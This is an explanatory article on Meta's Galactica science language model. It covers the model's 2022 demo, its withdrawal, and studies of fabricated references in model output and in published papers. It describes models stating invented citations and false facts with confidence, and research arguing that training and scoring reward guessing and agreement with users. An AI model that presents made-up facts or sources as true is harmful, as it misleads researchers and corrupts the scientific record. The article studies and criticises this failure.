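# Galactica as a case study in hallucination and release norms for language models

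## The model, the people behind it and the three days it was online

Galactica was a large language model for scientific text. Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, put it online on 15 November 2022. It took the public version down on 17 November, after scientists had spent two days posting examples of the model's false statements and citations of nonexistent papers. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later. People still bring up Galactica when they argue about how developers should release AI models or what such models may do to the scientific record.

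A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. The program stores what it has learned in a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

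A model that has had only its main training is called a base model, and it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since documents of both kinds exist. Developers therefore usually train a base model further on examples of requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They may also train it to refuse some requests. A demo is a web page where the public can try a model that the developer hosts. Galactica's demo ran a base model, which helps explain much of what happened next.

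### Papers with Code and its founders

The team behind Galactica started outside research. Ross Taylor, the project's research lead, told the team's history to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. In 2018 Taylor had just left a job and joined a start-up incubator, where he met Robert Stojnic. The two tried out various tools for machine learning, including a small website for people who wanted to reproduce a paper but could not find its code. They thought the site fairly trivial, but it outgrew their other projects. Over one Christmas they indexed every table of benchmark results they could find, and the site, Papers with Code, grew to a million monthly users.

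Stojnic was chief executive and Taylor chief technology officer of their company, Atlas ML, according to the start-up programme Entrepreneur First. Facebook, now Meta, bought the company in 2019; Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) dates the move to December. Meta kept the site running until July 2025, according to the course provider Coursera. Niels (2026), an engineer at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has since been reviving it.

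Entrepreneur First says Stojnic has a Cambridge doctorate in computational biology and describes him as one of Wikipedia's early core developers. *Wikipedia Moving to New Search Technology, Elasticsearch* (Price, 2014) independently supports the Wikipedia claim. It quotes a Wikimedia engineering post that credits Stojnic, a volunteer, with writing most of the search system that all Wikimedia sites had used since 2005 or 2006. He did this work years before he helped create Galactica, a model meant to replace search.

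The Galactica paper lists nine names, with Taylor first and Stojnic last. By custom the last place often goes to a senior member of the group, but it doesn't show what Stojnic did on the model or at the launch. He appears to have made no public statement about the episode. The team's account comes from Taylor, and the opinions in it are Taylor's own.

Taylor told Lambert that after joining Meta, the founders concluded that large models would soon do the work of the many small ones behind their site, and they moved into research. There were seven or eight of them, and language models were not yet a priority at Meta.

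### What the team built

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) opened *Galactica* with the old complaint that scientists publish more than anyone can read. In May 2022, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. Taylor and colleagues argued that search engines do little about this because they only point to places where people have already organised knowledge, such as Wikipedia or the protein database UniProt, and people still have to write those entries. They proposed that a language model trained on the literature could write review articles, encyclopedia entries and lecture notes on request, and might also connect findings that no single reader had put side by side. They expected such models to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

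They also had a more immediate use in mind. Taylor told Lambert that the team had an agreement to supply a writing assistant to Overleaf, an online editor in which many scientists write their papers. An author who wanted a citation would prompt the assistant for one.

The team trained Galactica in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. They limited the size of the largest so that a well-equipped university group could run it on a single server of Nvidia A100 chips. The training corpus held 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers. Most of the rest was computer code and reference works, with smaller amounts from scientific databases and a small, filtered part of the general web. The corpus also contained chemical formulas and protein sequences, enclosed in special markers so that the model could relate a molecule to the text about it. Other markers set off citations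 and step-by-step reasoning.

The corpus was deliberately small by the standards of the field. Other developers scraped the web with little selection. Taylor and colleagues point out that half of the training text for PaLM, a Google model, was social media conversation. They asked whether they could "make a working LLM [large language model] based on a curated, normative paradigm". If so, developers could choose a model's training text, much as the builders of older expert systems chose the rules, and models would learn more from each token.

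Because the corpus was small, the team trained the model on it about four and a quarter times, for a total of 450 billion tokens. Earlier work had suggested that repeating training data harms performance. Here the error on text held back from training kept falling through four passes, and the largest model began to overfit only at the start of the fifth, improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. Taylor and colleagues thought that either the quality of the selection or something about scientific data in general might explain this, and left the question to later work. The finding is therefore consistent with the hypothesis about curation but does not fully test it. A test would require training the same model on an equally large but unselected body of scientific text.

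The label "base model" is slightly loose for Galactica, because the team mixed 358 million tokens of worked tasks, such as questions with their answers, into the main training. They did this so that the model would handle common requests without further tuning, but said that instruction tuning would still likely be useful follow-up work.

Galactica's benchmark results were good for 2022. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, the largest Galactica model wrote out 68.2% of them correctly, against 49.0% for the latest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 at the time. The team marked the answers by hand. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Galactica scored 20.4%, while PaLM, with more than four times as many parameters, scored 8.8%. Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text, reached 33.6%. Galactica also set a record of 77.6% on PubMedQA, a test of questions about biomedical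 research. These figures are now dated. In the Lambert interview, which took place after Meta had released its Llama 3 models, Taylor described MATH as almost solved.

All three tests require short answers that a marker can compare with a known answer. Visitors to the demo could request an entire article on any subject, and a score on equations is weak evidence of how many sentences in such an article will be true.

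### From 15 to 17 November 2022

Taylor told Lambert that the team put up a demo because they wanted to be first and because, with eight people against perhaps two hundred at OpenAI, a public page looked like the fastest way to learn how people would use such a model. They suspected that the demo might be premature. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reposted a year after the launch, Taylor added that the team had wanted to see which scientific questions people would ask, partly to gather material for instruction tuning, which would have made the model better suited to the public.

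Papers with Code announced Galactica on Twitter on Tuesday 15 November, promising a model that could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems, generate encyclopedia articles, write scientific code and annotate molecules and proteins (reproduced in Greene, 2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, went further the same day, writing that users had only to type in some text and Galactica would produce a paper with relevant references and formulas. MIT Technology Review later criticised him for that post. The demo page warned that the model could hallucinate, meaning present false or non-existent things as fact.

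Within hours, scientists were sharing bad output from Galactica. The team had pitched the model as a remedy for researchers overwhelmed by papers. On 16 November Dan Elton objected, in a post reproduced in The Decoder's *Danger to science*, that it would produce endless plausible text with serious mistakes in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model a danger to science. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on several topics and published the results. Greene, a journalist, got it to write a research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Others found that a content filter blocked whole subjects.

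Some visitors were mostly amused. Users of the proof-checking language Lean traded examples of Galactica's output through the morning of 17 November in a discussion thread titled *Galactica* (Xu, Ebner and colleagues, 2022). One of them, Johan Commelin, entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a well-known project to check a difficult modern theorem by computer. Galactica returned an encyclopedia entry about an Xbox 360 game, with a developer, a publisher, two release dates and an alien hero called Rex. The format was right and the details were specific, so a reader who had never heard of the project would have had no reason to doubt the entry.

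Meta took the demo down that Thursday, early in the morning according to Vice, presumably in US time. The argument continued afterwards, and LeCun was still replying to Greene on Twitter on 18 November.

Accounts agree on the demo's dates but differ on how long it lasted. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* reports that Meta paused it two days after launch, which is the time that elapsed. VentureBeat (2023) gives three days and an end date of 17 November, which is consistent if one counts the 15th, 16th and 17th. MIT Technology Review also gives three days.

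Meta withdrew only the web page, which had let people use Galactica in a browser without servers of their own. In its notice the team told researchers that the models remained available, and on 19 November Junyan Xu pointed the Lean users to the copy on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2026 anyone could still download the largest version from Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* under a non-commercial licence, and the page showed 701 downloads for the previous month.

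### Why the demo came down

People at Meta have explained the withdrawal in several ways that do not quite match. The first statement came from the team, which thanked everyone for their feedback and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now", but gave no reason. When Vice and MIT Technology Review asked for one, the company referred them to the same statement.

LeCun was blunter, writing above the notice, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The remark blamed users and critics. He also gave a more sympathetic explanation, which Gizmodo repeats from CNET, that the team had been "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". By that account, Meta took Galactica down to spare its own staff, and whether the output was dangerous was barely a factor.

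A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, gave almost the opposite emphasis, telling VentureBeat that the company removed the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". In her view, Galactica had always been a research project with a low-key release, but the public had expected a product. Parts of this account are hard to reconcile with other evidence. LeCun's launch-day post was not low-key. A Meta spokesperson had also said in 2022 that there were "no product plans", yet Taylor told Lambert that the team had "immediate product integrations" in mind, including the Overleaf agreement. Perhaps Pineau and the spokesperson meant that Meta planned no product of its own, but the team still expected working scientists to use the model soon.

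Taylor gave Lambert the strangest account of why the demo came down. He said that the criticism, which he considers overblown, had reached a point where things did not work out. He then said that he was not sure he could discuss why the demo was removed, and that people would be astonished if they knew the true reasons. If he is right, the public explanations leave out something important. But he gave no hint of what it was, and he had found the launch traumatic, so his remark is weak evidence until someone explains it.

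All the accounts are compatible with public criticism having prompted the withdrawal, and nobody at Meta has pointed to a technical fault or a legal order. The team's distress, which LeCun described, and concern about the public being misled, which Pineau described, could both have been real considerations for different people at the company on the same morning. LeCun, Pineau and Taylor have not named the person who made the decision.

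## Hallucination: why a model trained on papers made up references

Taylor and colleagues described the fault before any visitor to the demo encountered it. When discussing whether language models can store knowledge, they conceded that weights are unreliable for this because "models may blend information together", which they called hallucination. They also saw a use for this blending, since it lets a model associate things that no single document connects. But a model that can relate one paper's method to another paper's problem can also attach a real author to a nonexistent title.

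### What counts as a hallucination

Blending is a hypothesis about the cause of hallucination, but most definitions describe the output, which is fluent text that presents something false or non-existent as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such text "plausible falsehoods". *Common errors in Generative AI systems used for knowledge extraction* (Havlik and Pias, 2024) takes an older definition from a survey of the field, covering text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition suits summarisation, where a reader can compare the summary with the original. Visitors to Galactica's demo often supplied only a title, so there was no source text to compare the output with.

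A fabricated reference is the clearest example of hallucination. Havlik and Pias checked sources ChatGPT listed on the environmental impact of language models. One was "The Carbon Footprint of AI: A Major Problem", supposedly a University of Massachusetts study, but its link led to a physics paper about dark matter. Another source on the list was real and correctly linked.

A model can also make a false statement about a real thing, as Galactica did when it described the Liquid Tensor Experiment as an Xbox game. Its developers included a smaller example in their documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software. They gave the model the chemical formula of glycine, a common amino acid, and it returned the name "2-amino-2-oxo-acetic acid". They noted that the prediction was wrong.

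A faithful continuation of a false premise is harder to classify. The documentation tells users to begin an encyclopedia article with its heading and a paper with its title. When a user requests a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, as Greene did, the falsehood is already in the prompt, and the most likely continuation argues for those benefits. This is not hallucination under the survey's definition, because the text is faithful to what the user provided. It may fit Kalai and colleagues' definition, which covers plausible falsehoods, but they make an exception for requests for fiction. A satirist and someone who believes the premise can give a base model the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't show whether the exception applies.

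Taylor told Lambert that many of the people who prompted the demo for articles were being malicious. Their examples are weak evidence of how often the model invented things for people who asked in good faith, though they are better evidence that it would write from a dangerous premise. If such an article cites papers that do not exist, those references are fabricated regardless of the premise.

### How Galactica wrote a citation

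When preparing the corpus, the team replaced each citation with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, placed between opening and closing reference markers. For instance, where a paper cited the original work on one kind of neural network, Galactica's training text had "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the markers.

To get a citation from the finished model, a user typed some text followed by the opening marker. The model then generated the reference token by token, like any other text, until it produced the closing marker. In the documentation's example, the user types "The Transformer architecture" and the marker, and the model correctly continues with "Attention is All you Need, Vaswani". No software consulted a list of papers during this process, and the same procedure produced both real and imaginary titles.

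Taylor and colleagues compared this with retrieval, or looking up stored documents. One of their three retrieval systems matched keywords against titles, abstracts and passages in which other papers cited the work. The other two compared texts by meaning, one of them after further training on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers. In the first two tests below, the model had to name the paper that introduced a concept. In the third, it was given a passage from a paper held back from training, cut off just before a citation, and had to name the cited paper.

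| Test | Items | Largest Galactica model | Best retrieval system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Citations in context | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

These are good results for a program with no list of papers to consult, and they help explain why the team thought a language model might replace search. But the scores don't show how the model failed. A miss could be an invented reference, but it could also be a real paper that was wrong for the sentence, or one that supported the sentence but wasn't the one the original author cited. Taylor told Lambert that when the model lacked a specific paper to cite, it sometimes gave a general review instead.

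A retrieval system can only return documents from its index, so when it makes a mistake, the reader can open the paper and see that it is irrelevant. A model that generates references can cite a paper that does not exist, and the reader may spend some time looking for it.

In an appendix, the team reported how often a smaller model, with 6.7 billion parameters, hallucinated references. They divided its misses into "incorrect" and "hallucinated", presumably meaning real but wrong papers and non-existent ones. For machine-learning methods whose papers the dataset mentioned only once, the model got 13.8% right and hallucinated 54.5%. Hallucinations fell to 15.8% for papers with 10 to 24 mentions and to zero for those with 500 or more. In a second test, on the papers that introduced datasets, hallucinations fell from 62.5% to 6.1% over the same range.

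The appendix also compares citing papers by title with citing them by alphanumeric code. With codes, the model hallucinated 3.5% of the references to papers with a single mention, but it got only 1.8% right. The team chose titles because they gave more correct citations overall, while acknowledging that they would also lead to more invented references, particularly in smaller models. So part of Galactica's trouble with references came from a deliberate trade-off. The team did not publish the same breakdown for the 120-billion-parameter model, so how often it invented papers is unknown.

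### The temperature of the demo

Taylor has another explanation for the demo's bad references. He told Lambert that citation "actually worked really well", but that the team turned the temperature up to 0.7 for the demo, which improved the prose and made the citations less accurate. He thinks people concluded that generated citations do not work when they had mostly seen an implementation problem.

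Temperature controls how often a program picks a less likely next token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program picks it with probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, the exponent is about 1.43, which turns them into 0.482, 0.179 and 0.037. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The most likely token is now slightly more likely than at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the program still picks another token 31% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 100%. When Taylor says the team turned the temperature up, he must mean from a lower setting.

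In ordinary prose, a second-choice word usually does no harm and helps avoid repetition, but a title has only one correct wording. If a title takes ten tokens and the right one has a 0.69 chance each time, the model completes it correctly about 2% of the time. If the model instead gives the right token 0.95 and a single rival 0.05, the same temperature raises the 0.95 to about 0.985, and the whole title comes out right about 86% of the time. Always taking the most likely token would produce the correct title in both cases. Temperature therefore causes the most errors in titles that the model has learned weakly, which are likely to belong to papers that few others cite.

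Whether this explains the difference between the tests and the demo depends on how the team generated citations in the tests, which they did not record in the paper. The only sampling method they name there was used in a test for toxic language. According to the blog Towards AI, the software they released picks the most likely token unless the user changes a setting. One can infer from this that the citation tests may well have worked the same way.

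Even if this reading is right, it leaves a lot unexplained. It implies that the largest model missed 48% of the machine-learning papers and 63% of the citations in context without choosing any tokens at random. The glycine error also appears to have come from the default setting. A lower temperature would probably have given the demo better references, especially to famous papers, but it could not have supplied titles that were not stored in the weights.

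### Whether clean data cures falsehood

Galactica's results also help test the idea that models produce falsehoods because the web is full of them. Taylor and colleagues had worried that models trained on unselected text would mirror its misinformation. They trained Galactica on a selected corpus and tested it on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica model scored 26%. OPT, a general model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, scored 21%, and BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, scored 19%. The three smallest Galactica models also scored 19%.

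If bad data were the main cause, a model trained on journals should have done far better than this. Taylor and colleagues drew much the same conclusion. The comparison is imperfect, because the models differ in size and Galactica's training included worked question-and-answer tasks. TruthfulQA is also weak evidence about invented references. On those, the team wrote in the model card on Hugging Face that an academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts". This fits the results in their appendix.

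Pineau nevertheless told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The article gives no figures. Galactica's lead on TruthfulQA offers her claim some support, but it did worse than OPT and BLOOM on Known Unknowns, which tests whether a model can recognise questions that have no known answer. The Galactica paper reports scores of 41.3% for the largest Galactica model, 52.2% for OPT and 50.0% for BLOOM. The test has only a few dozen questions, so the gap could be chance.

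Testing the claim would require counting false statements or fabricated references from several models given the same prompts, and nobody appears to have done this. Even then, the result would depend heavily on the prompts. For example, the smaller Galactica model's rate of fabricated references ranged from zero to more than half, depending on how often other papers had mentioned the work in question.

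### Why training does not reward truth

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng (2022) blamed the training objective for hallucination. Developers train a language model to make the text in its corpus as likely as possible, and Ng pointed out that a model that makes up facts can do well on this measure. For example, a sentence with the wrong distance to the Moon matches the correct sentence in nearly every token. Ng thought the remedy would be a different objective or, more likely, a different model architecture.

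One might reply that if every document in the corpus were true, likely text would be true text. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, give a mathematical argument against this. They imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

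$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err with the subscript iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements that it misclassifies. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. Their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies at that threshold, and ordinary training tends to make it small. So a model that cannot distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones will generate false ones, even if its training data contained none.

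The result applies most strongly to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts about a person. Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate for such facts after the main training should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

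The theorem predicts that Galactica would invent references most often for the papers its corpus mentions least. It does not predict the 54.5% figure, because a paper's subject narrows down its title, which makes titles less arbitrary than birthdays. In an example close to Galactica's problem, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three gave plausible but wrong titles.

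Their argument does not depend on the architecture or on predicting one word at a time, which counts against Ng's guess that a new architecture would help most. It does allow for systems that never hallucinate, such as a program that uses a fixed database of answers and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". But such a program would be a poor model of language, and a base model is trained to be a good one.

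Instruction tuning and other further training could teach a base model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. With a threshold of 90%, each error loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer should then abstain, because answering would earn it 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average.

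Other researchers focus more on the people who rate a model's answers during further training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to sound sure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them, which could make a model more likely to accept a false premise. Galactica had no such training, so neither effect can explain its made-up references.

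The same article cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The proof may not conflict with the database example, because a system that declines to answer also fails to match the truth but doesn't present anything false as fact.

### Fabricated references since Galactica

Language models continued to fabricate references after Galactica. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) traces systematic measurement of the problem to Walters and Wilder, who asked two OpenAI models in 2023 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fabricated references paired real authors' names with fictitious titles, which makes them hard to spot without looking them up.

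Later counts of made-up references do not show a steady decline, partly because researchers choose different topics and count different things. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Algaba and colleagues of 274,000 references that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, produced from its weights alone. Only 40% to 50% existed. About 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field, a popularity bias much like the one Taylor and colleagues found in Galactica. Across the 13 models in *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid citations ranges from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. None of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026.

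Taylor and colleagues recommended retrieval, the obvious remedy, for future work. They had relied on weights alone to see how far that would go, and thought that even larger models would probably need retrieval for fine-grained facts. Later evidence is less encouraging. The GhostCite researchers found that online search had no consistent effect across the models they tested, though it may have helped some and hurt others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports that models still fabricate citations when they can search the web.

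*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) suggests that a model connected to a database of papers may still corrupt a record while processing the search results. Even with the correct title in its input, the model writes the reference one token at a time, as Galactica did, and any token can differ from the record. Software that copied the record directly into the bibliography would avoid that error, but the model could still choose a paper that does not support the sentence citing it.

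## False science that sounds authoritative: the critics' argument and the replies

Galactica's critics worried less about fabricated references, which anyone can expose by looking them up, than about the sentences around them, which read as though someone who knew the literature had written them. Technical terms, exact figures and citations make readers more willing to trust scientific prose, because a person usually needs training to produce them. A language model can produce them without having done any of the work, so readers may trust content that does not deserve it.

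This worry overlaps only partly with hallucination. A hallucinated date in a chatty message may persuade nobody, and a review article with no false statements can still mislead by leaving out the studies that disagree. Disinformation is different again, because someone spreads it to deceive. Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Flooding the academic zone with shit?*, describe a deliberate case, an article that disputes the human causes of climate change and has the chatbot Grok 3 as a co-author. They call it an "academic deepfake" and see such papers as a way to manufacture doubt. Galactica's critics also feared deliberate fakes, but much of their argument concerned honest people, such as a tired author who pastes in a generated paragraph and believes it.

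### Two ways of testing the demo

Michael Black asked Galactica about subjects he knew. In a thread that Vice quotes, he wrote that in every case the output "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Some of it included links to code repositories that did not exist.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, ran a similar test on launch day, and his *Experiment with GALACTICA* (2022) lists what the model got right and wrong. He requested an encyclopedia article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, but got one about Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested general relativity. The article included a warning not to confuse "GP-B" with Gravity Probe B, though as far as he could tell they are the same thing. It also described Leonard Schiff, the physicist who proposed the mission, as a graduate student in 1960, although he had received his doctorate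 in 1937.

Davis also requested an article on the transit of Venus, when the planet passes in front of the Sun. The article opened with a correct definition, then claimed that Aristarchus recorded a transit in 362 BC, long before the telescopes needed to do so. It also gave a long list of transit dates that included 1620, 1621 and 1622, although transits come in pairs eight years apart, roughly one pair a century. Far more readers would suspect that list than would think to check Schiff's doctorate.

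Snoswell and Burgess, two researchers writing in The Conversation, had the same experience with concepts from their own fields. Galactica used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms.

Not every ordinary request failed. A commenter on Gelman's post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* shared Galactica's unedited article on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and it is a competent introduction. Word embeddings are a staple of machine learning, so this fits Taylor and colleagues' finding that the model handled citations best when the papers were popular. The testers' examples show that serious errors came easily, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because all these testers chose their own subjects and published what struck them.

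Other visitors asked for things that no expert would write. In The Next Web, Greene described getting papers and encyclopedia entries on the benefits of suicide, antisemitism and eating crushed glass. The papers on glass recommended eating it as a source of "dietary silicon", a real subject of research. In *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, an article in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors run, JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues mention a generated literature review in which pigs that ate crushed glass gained weight and died less often.

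Greene's examples show what a malicious person could get from Galactica, while Black's and Davis's are relevant to the risk for a scientist who asks it a sensible question.

Janelle Shane tried both kinds of prompt for her blog, AI Weirdness, using a smaller version of Galactica because the demo had closed. The model generated the claim that 28 giraffes had flown on lunar missions. It also gave the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser as about 11 watts, which she says is roughly a billion times too high. Shane doesn't accept that leading questions are misuse. People have to name what they are searching for, so a model that supplies it whether or not it exists is a problem for honest users too.

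### Black's prediction

The Decoder quotes Black's prediction, based on his tests, that Galactica's text would feel real, "slip into real scientific submissions", be hard to detect and influence how people think. The demo supported some parts of the prediction much better than others.

Galactica's text often passed as real. JPxG and colleagues asked the model for an article about their own newspaper and thought a person could have written the result, except for its made-up history of the newspaper as a print publication.

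Some errors were harder to detect than others. Checking a reference takes a minute, but a reader will notice a muddled algorithm only if they already know the algorithm. Snoswell and Burgess concluded that if users must be experts to check an explanation, the model is useless for explaining things. That is a little strong, since a novice can compare the explanation with a textbook, but they would first have to suspect an error, and the style of the text makes that less likely. Black did not think a warning about hallucination would be enough, because nobody could withdraw the text once it was in circulation. The warning was also on the demo page, so it would not be included when someone copied an article into a manuscript.

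Testing the model could not show whether its text would enter submissions, because that depended on authors, reviewers and editors. Black expected that researchers would start being cited for papers they had never written, and that other authors would then copy those citations. He had the least evidence for his claim that all this would change how people think. For that to happen, readers would have to believe the false parts and act on them.

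### Other objections, and the answers to them

The linguist Emily Bender would have objected even if Black's tests had gone well. She argued that a language model has information only about how words are distributed in its training text, so any true statement it makes is true by accident. In their podcast episode *Stochastic Parrot Galactica*, Bender and Hanna (2022) accused Meta of mistaking the form of research for its content. Bender also asked whether the team had done any user studies. She doubted that someone writing in a second language, tired and close to a deadline, could judge whether the suggested text expressed their ideas.

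Black's thread also frustrated her. She and her co-authors had warned about the risks of large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), and she suspected that some scientists became alarmed only when the harm reached science. She acknowledged, though, that she and her co-authors had not considered text masquerading as science.

Taylor found it ironic that critics called the model "ungrounded". He told Lambert that when Galactica translated a chemical formula into a name and wrote "amino", the team could see its attention fall on the relevant part of the formula. (Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.) Nobody had trained it specifically to do this. The observation counts against the idea that the model merely strings together words that often co-occur, but it does not show that the result will be true. In the documentation's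 glycine example, Galactica gave a wrong name in which "amino" is correct and the rest contains the error.

In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus complained that Galactica mixed truth and falsehood too finely for people to tell them apart. By his count, 85% of its article about him was wrong. He also predicted that Galactica would be the tipping point for a huge increase in misinformation.

On 21 November 2022 LeCun answered fears of this kind by saying that if language models could so easily flood the world with harmful disinformation, "it would have happened already". Three days earlier, The Decoder had similarly observed that comparable models were openly available and that no flood of fake news seemed to have followed. This argument described the past reasonably well but was a poor basis for a forecast, since most people had never used a language model and ChatGPT would not be released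 for another nine days. It also did not answer Black, because LeCun was discussing people who flood the internet on purpose, and false text can also get into a submission through carelessness.

Chirag Shah, who studies search at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that models like Galactica reproduce patterns of words and so give a false sense of intelligence. He and Bender had argued earlier that people looking for information need ways to explore and make sense of it, which a single generated answer does not offer. The astrophysicist Miles Cranmer was more hopeful about Galactica. He advised people to treat it as an advanced search of incomplete secondary sources and never to trust the output as it stood. If people followed this advice, it would address much of Shah's objection.

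Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025) take the concern about access to information further in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, a critical analysis with no experiment, published in *AI and Society*. They examine how the model works to explain the gap between Meta's promotion and the output. They then argue that language models cannot do strong abduction, which means proposing a hypothesis that would explain an observation. This claim is harder to defend now that AI systems find proofs that mathematicians had not found, although explaining a strange measurement is a different task from proving a theorem. Finally, they use Katherine Hayles's theory of "cognitive assemblages" to argue that models could steer science through the way they order information, leaving less room for chance discoveries, which would matter even if every answer were true.

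Snoswell and Burgess argued that the training text itself was a problem. Published papers lean towards certainty and positive results, partly because researchers select the analyses that appear significant. A model that imitates those papers will express the same confidence even when it is wrong. The Galactica team had hoped that a curated corpus would make the model more reliable, but on this argument even a perfect imitation of the literature would sound too sure. Snoswell and Burgess did not measure the effect, and their argument remains plausible but untested.

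LeCun's main complaint was about the testers. He endorsed a post claiming that critics had "abused the model". In the comments under Gelman's article, he described Galactica as a very good predictive keyboard and said that condemning it over the crushed glass example was like banning kitchen knives because people can use them to stab. He added that most of the critics had never tried it.

Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied that if Meta wanted people to find weaknesses, these prompts were legitimate tests, since someone might well want antisemitic articles in bulk. He also pointed out that LeCun had advertised a program that would generate a whole paper, which is far more than a keyboard does. But Gelman said he had no idea whether the harm would outweigh the benefits, and he thought it a pity that the demo was gone. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Davis's reply to LeCun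 that a demo should not invite people to submit titles for encyclopedia articles if its creators don't want them to. A year later, Taylor partly agreed with the critics. In a statement that Willison reposted, he said that journalists had queried the model outside its domain, "but yes we should have known better".

The charge of abuse is fair if someone uses Greene's prompts to show how Galactica would serve a working scientist. It doesn't apply to Davis, who typed the kind of request the page suggested.

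Greene had also warned LeCun that well-meaning academics and journalists would be fooled. LeCun replied that it was their job not to be. Published papers now give some idea of how well academics have avoided being fooled.

### False references in the literature

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published Maxim Topaz and colleagues' audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 about one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

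The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. That is about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references they verified. They excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit probably missed many fabricated references.

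*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number of hallucinated references from the rise in references that match no known work. Some references failed to match even before language models, because authors mistype titles and databases have gaps, so only the excess over that earlier rate is counted as hallucination. The study covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. Its abstract, reproduced in Dispatches from Turtle Island's *How Common Are Hallucinated Citations In Academic Papers?* (2026), gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone. This is far more than Topaz's team found, presumably in part because the study includes preprints and other fields. The method does not prove that any particular reference was invented, and it would overcount if authors had also begun to cite more sources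 that databases do not list.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports a case very close to what Black described. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. Naddaf and Quill's analysis for *Nature* suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references.

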